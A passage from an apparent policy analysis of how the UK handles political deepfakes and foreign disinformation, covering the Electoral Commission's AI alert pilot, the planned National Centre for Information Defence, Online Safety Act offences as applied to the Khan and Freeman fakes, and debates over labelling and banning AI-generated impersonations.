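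In March 2026 the committee recommended a national centre, citing the bodies that France and Sweden had set up. Narayan was unpersuaded in April, saying that he was not satisfied with the scale of the UK's response but that institutional design was not holding it back. He argued that departments had built up distinct strengths, and that better law, firmer enforcement and investment in AI capability would achieve more than moving officials around. As a former civil servant, he thought reorganising Whitehall was "rarely the answer to a problem", but he offered to look at other countries' experience.

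Evidence from Moldova, which has a national centre, partly supports Narayan. Ana Revenco, the centre's director, told the Foreign Affairs Committee that her analysts document how fake accounts behave, publish what they can and share their findings with platforms. Getting a responsible answer from the platforms was probably the hardest part. By the time a company blocked the accounts, she said, the content had reached people and the effect of blocking was "almost zero". A British centre would have to deal with the same companies. Narayan's argument was weaker on accountability, since even with better enforcement Thornberry would not have known which minister to question about the Iranian accounts.

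The UK has no public protocol setting out how serious an incident must be before officials tell voters about it, or who decides. In its *Second reading briefing* on the Representation of the People Bill, the fact-checking charity Full Fact asks Parliament to require one in law, whichever body applies it. Full Fact wants criteria published before each general election, safeguards for independence from the government of the day, and a report to Parliament afterwards. Its model is Canada, where a panel of senior officials judges whether an incident threatens a free and fair election and can notify the public if it crosses a high threshold. A UK minister said in January 2025 that there were no plans for a Canadian-style protocol, given the unpublished processes already in place.

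Full Fact's best argument is that criteria agreed in advance would give officials some protection from accusations of concealment if they keep quiet about an incident, or of meddling if they speak too early. The protocol would help little against most political deepfakes, though. A clip of a party leader swearing at his staff would probably fall well short of a threshold like Canada's, so the candidate would still have to deal with it.

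### The Electoral Commission's deepfake alerts

The Electoral Commission, the independent elections regulator, is building a system to alert those candidates to significant deepfakes within three hours of their first being posted, according to *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026). Vijay Rangarajan, the commission's chief executive, chose three hours because that is roughly how long a fake takes to go viral. AI scans posts and passes suspicious ones to staff, who decide whether to alert the candidate or party. The commission does not try to identify the culprit first, since that can take weeks or months.

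Rangarajan was most worried about a fake that disrupts the vote itself. During Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a deepfake showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that she had withdrawn and the election was cancelled. She won, but Rangarajan thought a similar video in Britain would change a significant number of votes.

The commission ran a pilot during the local elections of May 2026. The AI analysed about three million posts and flagged 147. Staff judged ten of those to be "really quite misleading" and referred them to social media companies or the police. Only about one flag in 15 led to a referral, but 147 posts are few enough for people to check. Rangarajan did not say how many misleading posts the system missed, how many of the ten were deepfakes, or how quickly staff dealt with them. He said the posts had not had a very large effect.

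An alert of this kind might have helped Sadiq Khan in November 2023, when his office and the police had about a day to discredit a recording before a tense march. It would have helped Starmer less, because his allies and opponents were calling the clip of him fake within hours. The commission's alerts go to the person in the fake and the unit's warnings go to platforms, so the two could complement each other. However, this also means that two public bodies are scanning social media for election threats. Rangarajan said it was "not obvious" that the commission was the right place for large-scale monitoring, and that others could do it better if they shared the results.

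### The National Centre for Information Defence

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, announced on 22 July that he was breaking up DSIT. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigns online safety and "mis- and disinformation" to an expanded DCMS, the culture department where the unit began, and AI strategy to the Cabinet Office. It does not mention the unit, which would presumably return to DCMS. Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026) reports that two weeks later the MP Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, complained that ministers had still not confirmed which teams would go where.

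Commentators disagreed about whether this made the fragmentation worse. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) described technology policy as scattered across government. *Burnham's Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience*, published by the defence think tank RUSI, argued that putting one department in charge of protecting people from information threats, online and offline, made a disparate portfolio more coherent. Both descriptions are fair, because disinformation policy is now in the same department as media policy, but the officials who work on AI strategy are in another.

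On 22 September, Burnham told the UN General Assembly that he had ordered work to begin on a National Centre for Information Defence (NCID) "to detect, attribute and disrupt" hostile state disinformation. He accused Russian agencies of using bots and fake websites and of copying the branding of 28 British organisations, including the BBC. InternetUA's *У Британії створять новий центр інформаційної оборони* (2026), a Ukrainian report relaying Bloomberg, says he also warned that AI could increase the use of disinformation as a weapon. *UK gears up for fight against Russia’s disinformation machine* (Markovic, 2026) includes AI-driven fakes among the centre's targets.

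Thornberry was "absolutely delighted", and the Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) pointed out that it had recommended exactly this in March. Specialists were more guarded because Burnham had given few details. Martin (2026) reported in *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation* that the Cabinet Office was understood to be leading the initial work, with intelligence agencies, police, other departments and social media companies helping to decide how the centre would operate. Joe Devanny of King's College London said such a centre could be anything from "largely rebadging existing effort" to a serious rethink. Sophie Williams-Dunning, a RUSI analyst, hoped for an agency accountable to Parliament, not "one more unit" with similar resources to existing ones.

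The least settled part of the plan is the aim to "disrupt" foreign operations. France's agency, Viginum, detects and exposes them, but it has no explicit mandate to disrupt them and cannot take content down. It flagged four foreign incidents during France's 2026 local elections, after which its partners blocked nearly 200 accounts, according to Alliance4Europe. The group, which tracks influence operations across Europe, argues that governments already detect these operations well enough but lose time afterwards. A month after one Russian operation began targeting Poland's 2025 election, X had suspended four of the operation's 279 fake accounts. Alliance4Europe has an interest in this argument because it wants the centre to join European networks that do similar work to its own, but its figures are consistent with Revenco's experience of slow platforms. Chatham House's *In the UK’s fight against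 foreign disinformation* (2026) calls the centre vital and says the UK must also make better use of its existing resources.

The free speech dispute over the unit, ongoing since 2023, extended to the new centre within two days. Hurfurt (2026), in *Burnham's disinformation unit could repeat Covid-era censorship*, cited earlier British units' record of monitoring MPs and accusing newspapers of disinformation. Jankowicz (2026), in *The UK Gets Serious About Countering Disinformation*, asked whether the centre could survive a backlash over "censorship" like the one that in 2022 brought down the US government disinformation board she led. Viginum tries to avoid accusations of censorship by acting only on foreign operations that use fake accounts, bots or similar deception, and by never ruling on whether a claim is true.

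By mid-November the centre's remit was still undefined, as Alliance4Europe noted. Ministers do not appear to have said whether the unit will join it, work alongside it from DCMS or close. The unit acts on threats to UK audiences whoever is behind them, so if the centre absorbs it and covers only hostile states, deepfakes from other sources will fall outside its remit. A remit like Viginum's would have excluded the Khan recording, which no published evidence links to a foreign state.

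## Political deepfakes under the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 has no rule aimed at political deepfakes. It makes social media companies responsible for dealing with illegal content, so its main duties cover a fake recording of a politician only if posting it is a crime, which it usually isn't. Posting the fake Khan audio today would probably break none of the laws that ministers cite when MPs ask about deepfakes.

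### How the Act works

Companies must assess how likely their users are to come across illegal content, and run systems that reduce the risk. The duties are strictest for "priority" offences, including foreign interference, where companies must try to stop users from seeing the content at all. For most other crimes against individuals, they must take content down quickly once they know about it. Ofcom judges the systems, not individual posts, and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

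A company can treat a post as illegal without waiting for a court ruling. It needs "reasonable grounds to infer" that every element of an offence is present, including the poster's state of mind, and no reasonable grounds to infer that the poster has a defence. This standard is much lower than the one a criminal court would apply, but it is still hard to apply to deepfakes, because an anonymous post seldom reveals what the poster knew or intended.

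The Act also requires the largest services to apply their own terms of service consistently. This duty could matter more for political deepfakes, since a platform's terms can ban material that the law allows. But it covers only services on a register that Ofcom had still not published in spring 2026, and a company can reduce its obligations by loosening its terms.

The unit deals mostly with material the Act does not regulate. Kanishka Narayan, the DSIT minister, told the Foreign Affairs Committee in April 2026 that "a huge swathe of information" is legal but erodes trust in public debate over time. Parliament had decided not to cover it in the same way as illegal content. The unit can flag some of this material, but companies can ignore the flags without penalty. A company can be fined if its systems for dealing with illegal content are inadequate, but not for missing a single post.

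Narayan also said that the duties on illegal content and child safety had been in force for less than a year. That was true of the child safety duties, which began on 25 July 2025, but the illegal content duties were almost thirteen months old. The dates matter for the Khan clip, which appeared on 9 November 2023:

| Rule | In force from |
|---|---|
| Election offence of false statements about a candidate | 1983 |
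| Digital imprint rules | 1 November 2023 |
| Foreign interference offence | 20 December 2023 |
| False communications offence | 31 January 2024 |
| Platforms' duties on illegal content | 17 March 2025 |

### The Khan clip as a test case

The foreign interference offence has three conditions. The poster must engage in prohibited conduct, which includes misrepresentation. The conduct must be on behalf of a foreign power or intended to benefit one. The poster must also intend to cause an effect such as interfering with people's participation in politics or harming the UK's safety, or be reckless about causing it. Presenting invented words as a politician's own is clearly misrepresentation, and someone who posts them two days before a tense march may well be reckless about the result. The Khan clip does not meet the foreign power condition because it has no known link to any state.

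Ofcom and the government disagree about how demanding this offence is. Emily Thornberry, the committee's chair, read out a letter in which Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, called meeting the three conditions "a high bar", which made the threshold high both for platforms to act and for Ofcom to hold them to account. Narayan thought the threshold "relatively low", because platforms need reasonable grounds, not conclusive proof. He said he had seen no evidence from Ofcom that the threshold was a problem, but would try to change it if he did.

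Narayan was describing how much evidence a platform needs, while Dawes was describing how many things that evidence must cover. Dawes's description is more useful for deepfakes, because a platform can hardly infer a foreign sponsor from an audio file and an anonymous account. Thornberry asked for a single example of a platform removing foreign interference because of the new law, and Narayan had none to hand. Talitha Rowland, the DSIT director, said platforms do publish some of their removals, and that Ofcom must assess whether they are doing enough.

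The false communications offence can apply even when no foreign state is involved. Under *Online Safety Act 2023, Section 179* (2023), the sender must know that the information is false, intend it to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to someone likely to see or hear it, and have no reasonable excuse for sending it. People who shared the Khan clip because they believed it, as the man behind the Little Boats account apparently did, committed no offence under this section, even if sharing it caused trouble. The man behind HJB News, apparently the first to post the clip, is more likely to have committed the offence, but he denied making the clip.

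Even if prosecutors could prove he knew the clip was fake, they would also have to prove he meant to harm someone. Embarrassing a mayor or enraging his opponents is probably not enough. Messages showing that he hoped for violence at the march would make the case much stronger, but none are public.

The Good Law Project countered the police view with advice from the barrister Racheal Muldoon, who thought that Parliament probably intended section 179 to cover non-sexual deepfakes, including those of politicians. *Deepfakes* (2024), a letter to Ofcom of 30 May 2024 from the group's lawyers, Good Law Practice, summarises her advice. Muldoon also criticised Ofcom's draft guidance for advising platforms to consider the context of a message without giving examples of what was relevant, and suggested that positive results from detection tools should count. Those results would have been of little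 help with a recording like the Starmer clip, on which the tools and experts disagreed.

The advice is a reasonable reading of section 179, but it doesn't show that the police were wrong in November 2023. The letter dates the Khan clip to February 2024, but the clip appeared almost three months before *The Online Safety Act 2023 (Commencement No. 3) Regulations 2024* (2024) brought the offence into force on 31 January 2024. Saqib Bhatti, the minister who had answered MPs' questions about the clip, signed the regulations.

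The police had an older offence available, which section 179 later replaced. It covered knowingly false messages sent to cause "annoyance, inconvenience or needless anxiety", a much lower threshold of harm than section 179 sets, so in this respect the new law made political fakes harder to prosecute. The police statement gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether officers considered the older offence. Khan later said the clip's creator "got away with it" and that the law was not "fit for purpose", according to The Independent.

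Under election law, section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983 makes it an offence to publish a false statement of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct in order to affect the election result. The clip falls outside this offence because the mayoral election was almost six months away and Khan was not yet legally a candidate.

The copies that people shared in April 2024, some with appeals to vote him out, came closer. But section 106 excuses anyone who reasonably believed the statement, and courts distinguish attacks on a candidate's personal character from attacks on their politics. A fake in which the mayor sneers at Remembrance weekend and takes the marchers' side arguably attacks both. Full Fact also points out that the section dates from the era of printed leaflets, and that a cloned voice may not count as a "statement" under it.

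The digital imprint rules, which require certain online campaign material to show who is promoting it, had been in force for eight days. They cover paid political advertising from anyone, but unpaid posts only from parties, candidates and some other campaigners. HJB News's post was unpaid and the account was anonymous, so it needed no imprint. Even with an imprint, listeners would have learned who was promoting the recording but not that it was fake.

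### The George Freeman video

In October 2025 a fake video showed the Conservative MP George Freeman announcing that he was joining Reform UK. Freeman, who had been a DSIT minister until November 2023, told a Commons debate on 2 March 2026, *Representation of the People Bill* (2026), that he had received a flood of abuse on his phone before he knew the cause, and that his constituents were "deeply confused". He dated the video to November, but the Guardian had reported it on 18 October.

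Freeman complained to Meta, which told him the video broke none of its guidelines. Under the unit's criteria, that would also have ruled out a referral, and there is no public record of one.

Accounts of the police response differ. Mortimer (2026) reports in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* that the Metropolitan Police said the video did not meet the legal test for a crime. Freeman told MPs that the police took it seriously and, with the Crown Prosecution Service, encouraged him to bring a test case. He said he would have had to show convincingly that he was suffering psychological damage, and he was not prepared to tell his constituents that he couldn't take a joke. Both accounts could be true if the police thought there was no case without that evidence.

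If the police had the false communications offence in mind, Freeman's description doesn't quite match the law. Section 179 requires the sender to have intended harm, whether or not the victim suffered any. Evidence of real distress might help prove that intention. A more basic problem is that the offence protects individuals from harm, while Freeman's main complaint was that the video had misled voters and disrupted politics in his constituency.

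He could in theory have sued for defamation, but Mortimer notes that this is expensive and often means pursuing an anonymous account. Mortimer also found no sign of any prosecution for malicious communications over a political deepfake. Prosecutors have used section 179 for other falsehoods, beginning with people accused of spreading disinformation during the 2024 riots. Taylor Wessing (2024) described those charges as test cases.

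### Attempts to change the law

MPs tried to close some of these gaps through the Representation of the People Bill, which covers voting at 16, political donations and campaign rules. When a Commons committee examined it on 14 April 2026, members debated three proposals on deepfakes, set out in Hansard's *Representation of the People Bill (Seventh sitting)* (2026):

- New clause 10 would have made the government publish guidance within six months on how election offences apply to digital content, including deepfakes.
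- New clause 18 would have required campaign material to carry a statement if AI had generated or materially altered its images, audio or video.
- New clause 28 would have required a similar label, with the name of the AI system, on campaign material that AI had generated entirely.

The Labour MP Emily Darlington had tabled the proposals for guidance and for labels on wholly AI-generated material. The Green MP Ellie Chowns argued for both, and the Conservatives supported the guidance and the broader label. Samantha Dixon, the elections minister, opposed labelling for now, saying there was not yet "a reliable or widely adopted technical basis" for telling when AI had made or altered content.

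Her detailed objections were to the broader label, which she said would create a criminal offence even where the use of AI was trivial, automatic or unknown to the campaigner. She also said that police and the Electoral Commission would struggle to enforce it, that it was unclear how it should apply to people who republished material, and that any definition of generative AI might soon be out of date. Another MP worried about a "may contain nuts" outcome, in which campaigners protect themselves by putting an AI warning on everything and voters learn nothing from it.

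The labels would have done little about the cases that prompted them, because both proposals built on the imprint rules and would still not have covered an anonymous hoaxer's unpaid post. The Bill itself extends those rules to unpaid material from campaign groups that spend too little to be covered now, but Dixon said it would avoid undue burdens on individuals giving political opinions. HJB News would probably still not need an imprint under it.

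Dixon's case against the guidance was weaker. She said that Ofcom already advises platforms on which content is illegal, and that a second set of guidance from ministers would blur the line between government and regulator. But Chowns had pointed out that the Crown Prosecution Service and the Electoral Commission both wanted more clarity about deepfakes, and Ofcom's guidance is for platforms. Dixon accepted that section 106 had "potential issues". The government is reviewing the section and says it will clarify it where necessary to cover deepfakes.

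Even a clearer section 106 would miss many political deepfakes. PoliticsHome described AI-generated videos that used manipulated footage of politicians, including Starmer, to announce invented policies such as a 32-hour working week. These videos misrepresent government policy, which is not obviously the same as making a false claim about a candidate's character. Full Fact also complained that the Bill's scope had ruled out important amendments on online safety and media literacy.

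The Bill had its remaining Commons stages on 2 September 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Representation of People Bill* (2026), and then went to the Lords. In a debate there on 30 November, several peers called for a ban on AI-generated fake video and audio of politicians and candidates. The Labour peer Ayesha Hazarika cited the Freeman video and the fake withdrawal of Catherine Connolly from Ireland's presidential election. Mortimer reported that the government refused, again because there was no "reliable" way to identify AI-generated content.

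This is a good argument against a law that depends on detecting AI, because detectors make too many mistakes to support a criminal conviction on their own, but it is a weaker argument against banning deceptive impersonation. Freeman knew that he had not joined Reform, and a court could have established that without identifying the software that made the video. An offence of knowingly attributing to a politician words they never said would cover both human impressionists and voice clones. It would still be hard to apply to a supposedly private conversation like the one in the Starmer clip.

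The government has put more effort into voluntary labelling. Its labelling taskforce is meant to propose best practice. Dixon also offered to pass on MPs' concerns to the technology secretary. One approach, known as content provenance, is to attach a record of a file's origin and editing when someone creates it. In June 2026 the Bishop of Leicester asked ministers to press for common international standards for this (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Leicester asks about combatting AI deepfakes*, 2026). Provenance could help a broadcaster prove that its footage is real, but it is less useful against a hoaxer, who can use software that adds no record or strip the record out.

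Freeman wanted a broader law that would protect every citizen from having their identity stolen. The government had raised a similar idea in its consultation on copyright and AI, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025. It asked whether people needed more protection against digital replicas, meaning AI imitations of their voice or appearance, and discussed a "personality right" that would let them control such imitations. Narayan told the Foreign Affairs Committee in April 2026 that personality rights were within his brief. A personality right would spare victims from proving psychological harm, but if they had to sue to enforce it, they would face the same costs and anonymous opponents as in a defamation case.

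### The free speech case against a ban

Political satire often attributes invented words to politicians, so a ban on AI fakes could cover much of it. Freeman told MPs that humour and satire play "a really important role in our democracy", but thought that seriously misrepresenting an MP to mislead voters was different. Full Fact, which wants stronger rules, also says any amendment should protect satire, parody and legitimate political expression.

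The British cases show how difficult that would be to draft. The man behind HJB News said he published news with a sense of humour, and the Starmer clips may have begun as comedy too. An account's regular followers might understand a joke that deceives strangers once someone reposts it without the context. A law based only on the creator's intent would miss many harmful fakes, while one based on the effect on the audience could make comedians liable for what other people did with their work. A clear label on the original would give a comedian some protection, but it would spoil some jokes.

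A ban could also suppress genuine recordings. A politician caught saying something embarrassing could call the recording a deepfake, and a platform that faced large fines and had no reliable test might remove it to be safe. The government's doubts about detection strengthen this objection. Supporters of a ban could answer that the law should require evidence that a recording is false and that the person posting it knew it was, and should give the poster the benefit of any doubt. That would protect genuine leaks, but fakes as hard to disprove as the Starmer clip would stay up.

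Section 106 has made certain false statements about candidates a crime for decades, so Parliament already accepts some limits on political lies. Extending the section explicitly to fake audio and video would be a smaller step than a general ban and would leave most political speech outside elections unaffected. The extended section would not have covered the Khan clip of November 2023 or the Freeman video, because neither man was a candidate when the fakes appeared.
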